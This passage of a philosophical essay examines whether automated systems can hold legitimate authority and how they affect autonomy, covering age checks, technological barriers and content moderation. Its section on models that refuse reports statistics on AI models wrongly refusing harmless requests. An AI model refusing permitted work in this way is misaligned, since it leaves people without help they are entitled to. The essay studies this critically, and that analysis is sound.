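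Whether Raz or Darwall is right, accuracy alone does not give a machine authority over a person. Most of the systems that worry people predict or classify. They predict that a defendant will abscond, for example, or classify an account as fraudulent or a visitor as under 18. These systems resemble the pension expert, so even on Raz's view their accuracy is a reason to believe them but creates no duty to obey. The evacuation system is different, because once it has sent half the town north, the southern road is the right one for everybody else. If Darwall is right, even that system has no authority of its own, and any duty to follow its directions is one the drivers owe to one another rather than to the software.

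Raz later added that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, since otherwise they would be right to obey it only by luck. "To exist authorities must be knowable", he wrote in 2006. Kirby argues that Raz needs this condition to show that people under authority still rely on their own judgement, but that it conflicts with his view that governments may promote true values among citizens who reject them. Placani doubts that people can meet the condition. They may go along with an authority without believing that it is legitimate. They may have no common measure for comparing the value of a better decision with the value of deciding for themselves. The right answer may also be too vague for anyone to tell whether the authority is bringing them closer to it.

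This condition could in one respect be easier for machines to meet. Rost points out that Raz doesn't require people to understand an authority's reasoning, only to assess its track record, and a machine can have a very long one. Rost worries that people could not judge the record of a ruler far more intelligent than they are. With today's systems, the difficulty is more ordinary, because the institutions keep the records. Meta's users have only the company's word for its test results, and the selective labels problem leaves the same gap in a lender's records as in the bail courts'.

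Even an excellent public record would not satisfy the democratic objection. Rondel argues that Raz's account, which rests authority on sound decisions, cannot fully explain why democratic decisions bind people. Citizens reasonably disagree about which outcomes are best and who counts as an expert. Democracy gives each citizen an equal say, whereas rule by expertise gives some people's judgement more weight. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* also denies that normal justification captures when a democratic authority is legitimate. Cyr adds that for some decisions, being right matters less than the decision being "ours", and that a decision belongs to this group because people treat it that way, not because of its nature.

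Results still matter under this objection. Rondel concedes that democracies often produce unjust outcomes and that good decisions may explain part of a government's authority. He also mentions the suggestion that voters with a systematic prejudice could do worse than a coin toss. But the objection shows that writing better laws would not by itself entitle a system to replace a legislature. The objection is weaker against a machine that applies a law the legislature has already passed.

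### The threat of algocracy

Estlund constructed an argument for rule by experts, or epistocracy, to show what people who judge governments by results may have to accept. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, lays it out roughly like this:

1. Some outcomes are better than others whichever procedure produces them, and the legitimacy of public procedures depends on reaching those outcomes.
2. In any society, some people can tell better than others which outcomes these are.
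3. Procedures are more likely to be legitimate if those people have most or all of the power.
4. So legitimacy favours giving power to an elite of the knowledgeable.

Estlund rejects the conclusion because a procedure must also be justifiable to the people under it, in terms they can understand. Experts may fail this requirement, since they often know more than they can explain. Danaher thinks algorithms are even more likely to fail it. He uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do, and his own argument is shorter:

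1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves less room for either.
3. So that reliance threatens legitimacy.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space. The workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher fears that public administration could end up the same way after a series of sensible improvements. If a tax agency lets an algorithm choose whom to audit, he thinks citizens must be able to examine the factors it uses, though not every detail, rather than just know that it looks for likely evaders.

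Danaher's first premise sets a high standard for legitimacy. An applicant refused a visa by a human clerk also takes no part in the decision and may never learn the reason for it. Much of ordinary government would be illegitimate if legitimacy required participation in each decision. Some algorithmic systems would meet a weaker requirement, that citizens can examine the rules and get them changed. The points formula used in bail hearings, for example, is easier to examine than most judges' reasoning. Danaher expects trade secrets, machine learning and systems built on top of one another to make such openness very difficult, and he is probably right about a fraud model with thousands of inputs.

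He also considers whether the programmers are the real rulers. He replies that systems can develop beyond what their makers understand, and that rule by programmers would be another epistocracy anyway. Yet he doesn't want to dismantle the systems, because understaffed tax agencies, for example, can use them to catch evasion that people would miss.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity undermines a government's legitimacy only because opaque government violates duties that rulers owe and rights that the public holds. For example, a minister who hides her reasons from voters wrongs them. But algorithmic decision-makers do not seem subject to these duties in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that the usual standards apply to them with less force, and that critics need an explanation other than opacity for why algocracy is illegitimate.

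This would be a good reply if a machine ruled alone, since it makes little sense to accuse software of breaking faith with voters. But neither Meta's software nor a benefits agency's rules alone. An agency that adopts a system nobody can examine still owes claimants whatever it owed them before, so the complaint applies to the agency. Darwall's view also suggests one of the new explanations that Volkov calls for. If authority is part of a relationship in which people answer to one another, something that cannot owe anybody anything is a poor candidate for holding it.

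### Lazar on what, how and who

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. He thinks such power is open to objection even when good people hold it, because it exposes others to the risk of wrongful interference, puts them in an unequal relationship, and lets a few set the terms on which everyone lives.

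To answer these objections, the powerful must meet three standards, which Lazar calls the "what", "how" and "who" questions. They must pursue justified ends. They must keep within limits, apply known rules consistently and let people contest the results. And they must have the right to exercise the power, which he says comes from democratic authorisation when the power is that of governing. Competence and fair procedure together do not meet the third standard.

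Contact-tracing apps during the Covid-19 pandemic show how the third standard alone can fail. The apps needed a Bluetooth protocol that Apple and Google controlled. The companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not supplement the work of human contact tracers. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, leaves open whether they struck the right balance, but argues that the health authorities of democracies should have made the choice.

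Authorisation must also be public. In another of Lazar's examples, a town uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random, tells only the people chosen and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders a passer-by to pick up litter that she did not drop. She can't check his claim and he can't prove it, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any authority. He argues that this need for publicity creates a duty to explain decisions, which he thinks institutions owe mainly to the political community.

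These standards are hard for large companies such as Meta to meet, since no electorate chose their rules. Lazar relaxes them when the stakes are low, so a hobby forum could ban people largely as it liked. There is more disagreement about how far they apply to a platform where people earn their living, because the company can argue that its users' agreement is all the authorisation it needs.

### Borrowed authority and discretion

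An AI system may need no authority of its own, because it could carry the authority of the institution that deploys it. Drivers must stop at a red light because it shows what the highway authority requires, not because the lamp itself has authority over them. On this view, a benefits system binds claimants only if the agency has the right to decide on benefits and to use such a system to do so.

Lazar accepts something like this for programs that apply rules written in advance, which he treats as tools of the people who installed them. He is less sure about systems that learn their own rules and act too fast, or on too large a scale, for anyone to control. He suggests that a system very likely has power itself if it can substantially affect people, could have acted otherwise and is not under another agent's effective control. He considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases. But having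 power does not give a system authority. If a system really has slipped out of the institution's control, the institution is no longer making the decisions, so its right to decide cannot justify them.

Even without a dramatic loss of control, an AI system can impose decisions that nobody with authority chose. A company can hardly have authorised limits that a vendor trained into its chatbot without its knowledge. The same problem can arise whenever a rule doesn't settle a case. Suppose the law stops the benefits of anyone who misses an appointment "without good reason", and a claimant in a village misses hers because the only bus did not come. Neither the legislature nor the agency has said whether that is a good reason. A caseworker who decides is using discretion her job gives her. A system that learned from past cases will also produce an answer, but it may reflect what caseworkers thought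 in a city with a bus every ten minutes. Nobody with authority chose that answer for a village, and applying it consistently would not change that.

Legislatures have long given discretion to agencies that know more than they do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) examines how American administrative law controls these agencies and draws lessons for letting AI systems help govern AI. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be explicit when it hands over a question of major importance. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of the law that gives it power. Agencies must also give their true reasons, not justifications they think of afterwards, and let the public comment on proposed rules.

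A benefits office could adopt most of this. The legislature could say that it wants to penalise only claimants who made no reasonable effort to attend. Claimants could comment on the policy before the system applied it, and those in a village would probably mention the bus service. The agency could send unsettled cases to an official, publish her answers and have the system follow them from then on. However, the system would have to recognise unsettled cases, and a classifier can score an unfamiliar case without flagging it.

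The comparison with agencies holds only in part. Rost argues that delegation to experts succeeds because the legislature can monitor them, judge their performance and take the power back. Caputo hopes that researchers will eventually be able to explain an AI system's actions better than anyone can explain an official's. Rost is more cautious, noting that current methods extract individual features from a model without explaining its decisions.

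### Consent by ticking a box and by choosing an arbitrator

If people agree to let a machine decide, they may give it, or the institution behind it, a right to do so that accuracy could not give. Users of online services agree to terms by ticking a box, and often to later changes by continuing to use the service. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the philosopher A. John Simmons's conditions for counting such conduct as tacit consent. Everyone must understand that the conduct counts as consent, it must be clear how and when to consent, consenting must be easy, and the consequences of refusing must not be too harmful.

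Ticking a box does well on the first three. Continued use does worse, since many people won't know that the terms have changed. The cost of refusing varies. David Hume compared citizens who stay in their country to a man who was carried aboard a ship and can leave only by jumping into a stormy sea. Staying aboard does not show that he accepts the captain's authority. Social media users chose to join and can leave without risking their lives, but a business like Hanson's may lose its livelihood. Still, a terrible alternative does not always cancel consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who buy health insurance out of fear still owe the premiums.

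The content of the agreement is a bigger problem for Meta than its cost. Hanson agreed that Meta could ban her for fraud. She had committed none, so the agreement covers her ban only if she also accepted a procedure that would sometimes get cases wrong. Footballers accept mistaken decisions from referees, but they know who the referee is and roughly how he works. Lazar doubts that uninformed consent has much moral effect, and a user is badly informed if she cannot find out whether software will decide her appeal or how often it makes mistakes.

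Consent is more convincing when both sides choose who will decide. Suppose two building firms disagree about an invoice, then agree on an arbitrator who will use an AI system to read the documents and draft the ruling. Either firm could have gone to court instead, both know what the system will do, and neither controls it. Rondel recounts that Raz uses an arbitrator to illustrate dependence, because the ruling should sum up the reasons the parties already had. The arrangement also deals with Darwall's objection. The losing firm owes compliance to the other firm, which gave up its own chance to go to court, so neither firm owes anything to a machine. This would still be true if they had knowingly agreed to let the system decide alone.

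Much of this no longer applies if the arbitration clause sits in a standard contract that one side wrote before any dispute arose, because the other side has then only ticked a box. The two firms' agreement also cannot bind a subcontractor who took no part in it. A state can't rely much on consent either, because its benefit claimants never chose the agency. Raz gives consent a small role even in politics. Kirby explains that consent can make a government legitimate if it almost satisfies the service conception, but not if it falls well short.

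### Officials who can refuse an order

Automation also changes the relationship between rulers and the people who carry out their orders. The law professor Michael Livermore argues in *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) that liberal democracy depends on friction inside the state, where judges block orders, administrators demand justifications, and civil servants object or stall. He thinks even an elected government should meet this resistance, because it slows hasty and tyrannical uses of power.

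A government might order its benefits agency to cut off everyone who attended a protest. If 2,000 caseworkers handle the payments, the government needs most of them to cooperate, and some will refuse, stall or call a newspaper. With payment software, a few engineers can carry out the order by adding one condition. Keeping a person in the process may not help much. Livermore describes having isolated workers click "approve" all day as merely formal control, and he wants to preserve institutions in which officials can argue with one another and with their superiors.

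But officials also use their freedom to take bribes, help their relatives and indulge their prejudices. Albania's government announced that an AI system would select the suppliers for all public contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year, to end corruption. Criminal defendants can spend years longer in prison depending on which judge they get. Danaher reports the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that limiting human discretion protects minorities, and his suggestion that some of the unease about automation comes from a privileged majority that expects officials to be biased in its favour. Danaher does not endorse the argument, since developers can build the same biases into software. Officials can't be relied on to resist unjust orders either, since many have carried them out without complaint.

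Livermore concedes part of this and thinks automation may be defensible in Albania, but he sees a possible loss even there. Officials sometimes direct contracts to emerging communities to bring them into political life, and an algorithm may not be able to distinguish this from nepotism.

Official discretion does the most harm when officials are corrupt and the government above them is honest, and the most good when the government itself is the danger. Procurement often fits the first case. Detention, deportation and the loss of benefits can easily become the second, and a state that automates them cannot know who will be in power in ten years. An honest government can investigate corrupt officials, but officials have few ways to stop a corrupt government other than refusing to help. For powers that a government could turn against its opponents, this is a strong reason to keep officials who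 can refuse, even if decisions are somewhat less consistent.

Language models are a partial exception to Livermore's claim that an algorithm "will always salute sharply and carry out its orders", because, as Lazar notes, they refuse requests that break their developers' rules. A model might therefore refuse to cut off the protesters. But every copy of it would probably give the same answer, so the few people who train the model would hold a check that 2,000 caseworkers once held. A government that disliked the answer could also look for a model more likely to comply.

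## Autonomy: being told not to and being prevented

Officials can refuse an order because they are told what to do and can question it before they act. Drivers can likewise question a speed limit and disobey it, but not in a car that cannot exceed it. Many automated decisions also make disobedience impossible. Critics object that such decisions violate people's autonomy, even when they are accurate and the institution behind them is entitled to make them.

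### Three senses of autonomy

Suppose a 30-year-old woman wants to join an online forum for adults who are giving up drinking. The site estimates from her face that she is 17 and blocks her.

In one sense, autonomy means having options. Raz argued that people cannot shape their own lives without an adequate range of worthwhile things to choose from. The refusal takes away one option, which matters little if there are a dozen similar forums but a great deal if this is the only one in her language.

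Autonomy can also mean governing oneself by reasons, that is, working out what one ought to do and then doing it. The woman has an excellent reason to enter, but the software examines her face and cannot take that reason into account. An "adults only" sign would have left her to apply the rule to herself, and she would have done so correctly.

A third sense comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, whose best-known modern defender is Philip Pettit. On this view, people are unfree if they live under someone else's arbitrary power, even if that person leaves them alone. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but only because the master permits it. Republicans call the absence of such power non-domination. If the company can raise its age threshold without answering to anyone, it dominates the users it has admitted as well as those it has refused. A doorman has some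 arbitrary power too, but he can turn away only one visitor at a time, while a new threshold can shut out thousands of people at once.

A decision can respect autonomy in one sense but not in another. For example, a published cut-off that nobody can change on a whim removes options without dominating anyone. A doorman may listen to visitors' reasons and still admit only the people he likes.

### The argument from technological management

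In 1999 the American law professor Lawrence Lessig argued that software code regulates what people do online much as law does elsewhere. A record company can forbid copying in its terms of sale, or it can sell files that cannot be copied. The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls the second approach technological management. In *Law, Technology and Society*, he describes it as managing risks by making actions impossible when they might otherwise be subject only to rules. Private bodies do this as well as states. One of his examples is the golf cart. A club could tell its members to keep carts off the greens, or it could buy carts that stop at the edge.

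Brownsword contrasts this approach with "normative" signals, which tell people what they ought to do. The contrast supports an argument against barriers:

1. A rule addresses someone who can obey it, object to it, or break it and answer for doing so.
2. A barrier leaves that person nothing to decide.
3. Having this decision is valuable, even when the law is right to forbid the conduct.
4. So replacing a rule with a barrier has a cost, even if the barrier stops only what the rule forbade.

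The conclusion is modest, since it allows that the loss may be justified. The second premise is slightly too strong, because people can campaign against a barrier and sometimes get round it, but it is roughly true of someone facing one. Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. For example, a man who is prevented from poisoning his neighbour has not obviously lost anything of value.

### Whether to make crime impossible

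Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, examined government mandates that make a crime practically impossible for everybody. He writes that ordinary law enforcement tells people they "shouldn't" do something, while these mandates mean they "can't". A red-light camera is ordinary enforcement because a driver can still run the light and pay the fine, whereas a device that brakes the car at every red light makes the offence impossible. Rich also excludes court-ordered ignition locks for convicted drunk drivers, because a judge has found a reason to restrict those particular people. A lock in every new car would restrict people who have done nothing wrong.

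Rich, an American law professor, accepts that nobody has a right to commit crimes, but he sees several drawbacks to making crimes impossible. Punishment teaches people that an act is wrong, and they don't get this lesson if nobody can commit the act. Some crimes also do more good than harm, as when a driver speeds to get an injured person to hospital. Police and prosecutors can overlook such an offence afterwards, but a barrier would stop the driver from speeding at all.

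Disobedience can also expose a bad law. The US Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage after Mildred and Richard Loving challenged their convictions for breaking it, and struck down a Texas ban on gay sex after a similar challenge. If these states had been able to make the conduct impossible, there would have been no convictions to challenge. Rich adds that a barrier can hide the law itself, because people may not realise that the government is responsible for the missing option.

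Opponents of a barrier can sometimes challenge it in court without breaking any law. In November 2026, Australia's High Court heard two challenges to the country's ban on social media accounts for children under 16, one from a rights group and one from the online forum Reddit. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) reports that two 15-year-olds who had joined the rights group's case had to drop out because of concerns that they could be liable for legal costs if it failed. Unlike a person being prosecuted, who is already in court, someone who meets a barrier has to find the money and the will to start a case.

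Most lawbreaking is not principled protest, and Rich does not suggest that most laws resemble Virginia's. The value of disobedience is therefore a stronger reason to keep a rule breakable when the rule is more likely to be unjust or to apply to a case its drafters did not foresee.

### A breath lock, a speed limiter and a medicine cabinet

An alcohol interlock stops a car from starting if the driver has drunk too much. Rich discusses a version that the American government and carmakers were developing, which would measure alcohol passively from the driver's breath or skin. The legal limit was 0.08 grams per decilitre of blood, and the designers aimed for a precision of 0.0003 near that limit, so measurement error would affect few people. Breakdowns would be more serious because they could strand sober drivers. If drivers in a city start their cars a million times a day and the interlock breaks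 down once in every 10,000 starts, 100 people will be stuck every day.

The hard case for the interlock is a husband who has been drinking and is the only person able to drive his wife to hospital to give birth. An emergency override would help him, but Rich expects drunk drivers to misuse it, since alcohol impairs the judgement they would need. He also thinks a lock with no exceptions could persuade people to stay sober when someone may need them to drive. These arguments are strong because the offence endangers other people and the driver is already less able to govern himself by reasons. The offence also doesn't depend on the driver's intent. Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times* quotes a newspaper article in which Rich accepts perfect prevention for such crimes but warns that for most offences it threatens "our right to be free in our thoughts".

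Rich would even set the lock slightly below the legal limit, wrongly refusing some lawful drivers to stop more drunk ones. Criminal courts traditionally prefer the opposite mistake, on the principle that it is better to free ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person. Rich justifies the difference on the grounds that prevention does much less damage than punishment. His argument is reasonable when a refused driver only has to pay for a taxi, but it does not apply when a system closes an account on which a family's income depends.

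A speed limiter enforces an equally exact rule, but breaking that rule is a less reliable sign of danger. Some people could drive safely above the limit, and a sober driver may have a reason to speed that the device cannot detect, such as a badly injured passenger. The third premise is therefore more plausible here. Since July 2024 the European Union has required new cars to have speed assistance that warns the driver or slows the car, and the driver can override it. This leaves the decision with the driver, but it also lets reckless drivers ignore the device.

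A third device might be a medicine cabinet that opens only for the prescribed dose at the prescribed time. Unlike the other two, it mainly restrains the person it protects. A competent adult in pain at three in the morning may know that the prescription is wrong for tonight. How she treats her own pain is close to the matters that Raz thought people should decide for themselves, even at the risk of deciding badly. If her son installed the cabinet and keeps the code, she is also subject to his will. But there is little to object to if she asked for the lock because she forgets which pills she has taken and can have it removed next week, or if the lock is there to keep out her grandchildren.

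### What barriers have in their favour

A technical barrier can be less humiliating than an official. American police set up checkpoints to catch drunk drivers, and according to expert testimony that Rich cites, they arrest about 1% of the drivers they stop. The other 99% have to convince an officer that they are sober, and critics say police can place the checkpoints in poor neighbourhoods. An interlock that keeps a drunk driver's car from starting treats rich and poor drivers alike and makes these stops unnecessary.

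Barriers can also protect other people's autonomy. By Rich's figures, crashes involving drunk drivers killed more than 10,000 people in the United States in 2009. Anyone who counts the choice a barrier takes from the driver also has to count the choices those people lost by dying.

Some people choose their own barriers. Gamblers in Great Britain can register with Gamstop, a scheme that shuts them out of licensed gambling websites for at least six months. Gamblers who register are acting on a considered judgement about their own future weakness, so the barrier expresses their autonomy in the second sense even though it removes an option. A barrier that the state imposes on everyone for their own good does not rest on such a judgement. In the 1970s the American government briefly required that new cars not start until the driver fastened the seat belt, but Congress forbade the requirement after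 a public outcry.

Defenders of barriers also say that barriers are more predictable than officials. This is true of an interlock, because drivers can learn the limit and count their drinks, but much less true of AI systems. The woman outside the forum could not have predicted that the software would estimate her age as 17, and a user often can't tell how a language model will respond to a request until she makes it. An institution that replaces a clerk with an AI system may therefore get a barrier that is as unpredictable as the clerk, with no way to consider an objection.

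### Age checks

In facial age estimation, a visitor shows her face to a camera and a model estimates her age. The site compares the estimate with a threshold, then admits her, refuses her or asks for other evidence, such as an identity document. The threshold matters because the estimates are imprecise. In a 2024 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the most accurate software was wrong by about three years on average for a large set of visa photographs. Newer software may do better, and the error varies with age and image quality.

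With an age limit of 18, software whose estimates are off by three years on average would admit about 30% of 16-year-olds and refuse about 30% of 20-year-olds, assuming the errors follow a bell curve and are as likely to be too high as too low. Raising the threshold for estimated age to 25 would cut the share of 16-year-olds admitted to about 1%, but the software would then refuse about 90% of 20-year-olds and 9% of 30-year-olds. A high threshold is tolerable only if the people it refuses have another quick way to prove their age.

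Rich argues that compelling people to act generally intrudes on their autonomy more than preventing them from acting, so he considers a breath tube worse than a passive sensor. An age check restricts children, but even a perfectly accurate one makes every adult show a face or a document to do something the law already allows.

In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act has required services that allow pornography to use "highly effective" age checks since July 2025. Ofcom, the regulator, accepts facial age estimation and other methods such as photo identification and credit-card checks.

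Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s took effect in December 2025 and covers ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Platforms that fail to take reasonable steps to remove children's accounts face fines of up to A$49.5 million. *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a bill before parliament in June would double the maximum. Because the ban fines platforms and not children, it gives a 15-year-old no rule to obey or openly defy. Renee Jones, whose son Noah was one of the two teenagers who left the court case, has a related objection, as she thinks the ban will leave young people ignorant of the dangers of social media. She fears the problems social media brings, but she wants her son to learn to "identify the dangers" himself.

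Many Australian children still have accounts despite the ban. According to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026), Australia's online safety regulator surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 in March and April 2026 and found that 42.1% had an account on at least one restricted platform, down about a fifth from 52.4% before the ban. In the same survey, 81.5% had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks, but this overstates the ban's failure, because the law forbids accounts and a child can watch YouTube without one. A study in the British Medical Journal put continued use at 85%. ABC News gives the ages in that study as 12 to 17, while South China Morning Post's *Australia PM* (2026) gives them as 12 to 15. If the wider range is right, some of those teenagers were old enough to have accounts.

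Gaps in enforcement leave children with more options, but they don't answer the objection from autonomy. The children who get through are probably the more determined or technically skilled ones, not those with the best reasons to be there. Adults who are wrongly refused and unwilling to cheat remain shut out.

On 25 November 2026 Australia's parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires platforms to reduce foreseeable harms before they occur. It takes effect in a year, provides for fines of A$109 million or up to 5% of global revenue, and lets people sue platforms that breach the duty (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*). The opposition has promised to repeal it if it wins the 2028 election (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*). A law like this makes wrongly allowing something far more expensive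 for a company than wrongly refusing it. A platform that admits a child who then comes to harm may face a lawsuit or a fine, whereas one that turns away an adult usually loses a single customer. Companies will therefore tend to set high thresholds for access unless the law also gives wrongly refused adults a quick remedy.

### Models that refuse

The same Act bars AI chatbots from building emotional intimacy with children. To comply, a chatbot may have to judge a user's age and refuse some kinds of conversation with anyone it takes for a child, including adults it misjudges. Developers already train their models to refuse many dangerous requests, such as those for help making weapons, and some add a separate classifier that blocks answers that look harmful.

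How often models refuse wrongly depends on which requests are counted. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless questions that superficially resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process on a computer. Meta's Llama 2 model, running with its standard instructions, refused 38% of them outright. Early in 2025 Anthropic reported that new classifiers guarding against questions about weapons had raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of its ordinary traffic. The first figure is high because the researchers chose questions likely to confuse a model. The second amounts to 3,800 extra refusals per million requests, some of which may have been justified. Developers have since replaced both systems, so neither figure shows how often current models refuse wrongly.

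Some developers now reserve certain abilities for users they have vetted. In February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives people who verify their identity fuller use of its models for computer security work. Vetting restores some of the autonomy that a flat refusal removes, because a security engineer can explain who she is and why she needs the help. But she must give up her anonymity, and a private company decides who counts as a legitimate defender. If the company can withdraw her access at will, she is also more exposed to domination than she would be with a tool she owned.

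One reply is that a chatbot's refusal does not bind anyone who can get the answer elsewhere. A librarian who declines to help with a question has not forbidden the reader to search the shelves, and companies are normally free to decide what help they offer. This reply is convincing for questions that an encyclopedia answers, because the refusal delays the user by only a few minutes and leaves her options almost unchanged.

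The reply is weaker when the alternatives are worse, more expensive or unavailable for the same reason. That last case is more likely if many services run on one model. The reply is weakest for abilities that few systems have. A small hospital that cannot get a leading model to check its software for flaws will not find equivalent help in a library. An open model, whose weights anyone can download, may be an alternative, but only for people with the skill and equipment to run it.

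However, the other sources that make a refusal less of a burden on honest users also make it less effective against dangerous ones. Refusing to repeat what is in every chemistry textbook restricts hardly anyone and prevents hardly any harm, whereas refusing an ability that exists nowhere else may prevent a great deal of harm but leaves honest users without an alternative. A developer therefore cannot defend the same refusal by saying both that it keeps a dangerous ability out of the wrong hands and that anyone with a good reason can easily get it elsewhere. For the abilities most worth restricting, the developer has to justify the refusal by the harm it prevents and give people with good reasons a fair way to gain access.

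## Automated decisions about speech

A chatbot's refusal usually hurts mainly the person who made the request, but when a platform removes a post, everyone who would have read it also loses, and few of them find out. In late September 2026, less than two weeks before Brazil's presidential election, Meta took down the Instagram profile of Revelando Brasil, a journalism project. The day before, the project had posted a video about alleged links between the candidate Flávio Bolsonaro and political scandals. *On Eve of Brazil Elections, Meta Content Moderation Decisions Raise Questions* (Martins, 2026) reports that Meta restored the profile the same afternoon, after a public outcry, and that the project's two short videos reached nearly 25 million views. Without the outcry, many of those viewers would have missed a report about a candidate in the election.

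Speech is also harder to judge than age or blood alcohol, because whether words break a rule can depend on who says them and why. Protesters in Iran chant a slogan that literally means "death to Khamenei". Meta treated a post containing the slogan as a threat and removed it, but the Oversight Board overturned the removal because Iranians use the phrase to mean "down with Khamenei".

Fear of removal silences some people who have broken no rule. A user who can't tell where the limit is will stay well within it, especially if she could lose her account for a mistake. Evidence for this is mostly indirect. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that monthly views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell from about 3 million to 2.2 million within two months of the 2013 revelations about American internet surveillance. But he studied how surveillance affects reading rather than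 how the threat of removal affects writing.

These are reasons to be stricter about wrongful refusals of speech than about most other wrongful refusals. But they don't show that platforms should remove as little as possible, because some speech silences other people. The journalist whose face appeared under a bullseye on Instagram had reason to stop writing, and leaving the pictures up did not help her readers.

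### Prior restraint

A prior restraint blocks speech before anyone hears it, whereas a penalty comes afterwards. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought press freedom meant only freedom from prior restraints, and American courts still treat them with more suspicion than penalties. A prosecutor who wants to punish a newspaper has to prove a case about an article the public has read. A censor can stop the article with much less effort, and the public never gets a chance to judge it.

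Like a censor, a filter that checks posts at upload acts before publication, and it applies to every speaker. It is milder in one respect, because a writer whom Instagram blocks can publish elsewhere, while a writer who defies a court order can go to prison. Suspending an account also restrains future speech, even if the reason is past conduct. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), a state court had shut down a newspaper because of what it had already printed, and the US Supreme Court treated the closure as a prior restraint on later issues.

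The Supreme Court set out what a lawful censor must do in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman had shown a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that it would have licensed the film, but convicted him anyway. The Court overturned his conviction. It did not ban film licensing, but it required three safeguards:

1. The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film. The exhibitor does not have to prove that it does.
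2. Within a short period fixed in advance, the censor must either license the film or ask a court to stop it. Any restraint before the court rules may only preserve the existing situation, and only for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision.
3. The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland's system had none of these safeguards. The exhibitor had to go to court himself, and in an earlier case the first ruling had taken four months and the appeal six. The Court wanted judges involved because a censor, whose "business is to censor", may care less than a judge about free expression.

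A typical upload filter would fail every part of this test. The user has to complain, the company sets its own deadline, and no judge is involved. Judges could not hear a case about every blocked upload, but a platform could adopt the second safeguard by publishing a blocked post after a fixed time unless a person had confirmed the block. The platform, rather than the speaker, would then bear the consequences of delay. However, some threats would be published because nobody had reviewed them in time.

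### The European test for upload filters

Article 17 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms liable for their users' infringements unless they make "best efforts" to keep out works that copyright holders have identified. Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the parts that in practice require filtering.

In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court agreed that platforms with huge numbers of uploads could comply only by using automatic filters, and that this limits freedom of expression. It upheld the article because of its safeguards. A filter that "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content" would violate the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and users must remain free to quote, criticise and parody protected works. The Court also noted that platforms need only make best efforts to block infringing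 uploads, but must actually succeed in leaving lawful ones up. The law does not require them to block content if they could establish that it is illegal only by making their own independent assessment.

The judgment doesn't specify how often a filter may be wrong and still distinguish "adequately" between lawful and unlawful uploads. Software that matches clips against a library can detect that a video contains eight seconds of a film, but not whether the video uses them to mock it. In practice, the ruling therefore confines automatic blocking to clear cases, such as a whole film uploaded unchanged. German law presumes that small extracts are lawful if they make up less than half of the original work and the user has combined them with other material. The limit is 15 seconds for film or sound and 160 characters for text. These uploads normally stay online while the platform considers a complaint.

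### Why the American limits do not bind Meta

*Freedman* rests on the First Amendment, which restrains governments. In 2019 the Supreme Court held in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* that a private company does not become subject to the amendment merely by running a forum for other people's speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Court said that a platform's choices about which posts to include in a feed are protected expression. A state that ordered Meta to follow the *Freedman* safeguards might therefore violate Meta's First Amendment rights.

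Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Moody*, doubted whether the First Amendment would protect every moderation decision that a platform delegates. She asked about a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave the tool to work out what counts. It's unclear in that case whether any person has chosen which ideas to exclude. If courts share her doubt, a company that leaves more of the judgement to software will have a weaker claim that its removals are its own speech.

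The Constitution applies if officials coerce a platform into removing speech, but pressure is hard to distinguish from persuasion. Legum (2026) reports in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* that in 2025 the US Justice Department asked Meta to take down a Facebook page that tracked immigration agents in Chicago, and Meta complied.

Courts in other countries have gone further. In 2019, Germany's Constitutional Court ordered Facebook to restore a political party's page before the European elections (ABC News, *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil*, 2026). In October 2026, Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat both presidential candidates equally or face a daily fine of about $98,000.

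### Speed, volume and the people who have to look

Platforms would have good reasons to automate even if reviewers cost nothing. In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook. Over the next 24 hours, the company removed 1.5 million copies of the video. Its software blocked 1.2 million of them at upload, an average of 50,000 an hour, but missed about 300,000. No human team could have stopped that many uploads before anyone saw them.

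Automated moderation also spares people from viewing disturbing material. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to more than 11,000 current and former American moderators, many of whom said the work had caused post-traumatic stress. Keeping human reviewers in the process to protect speakers can therefore harm the reviewers.

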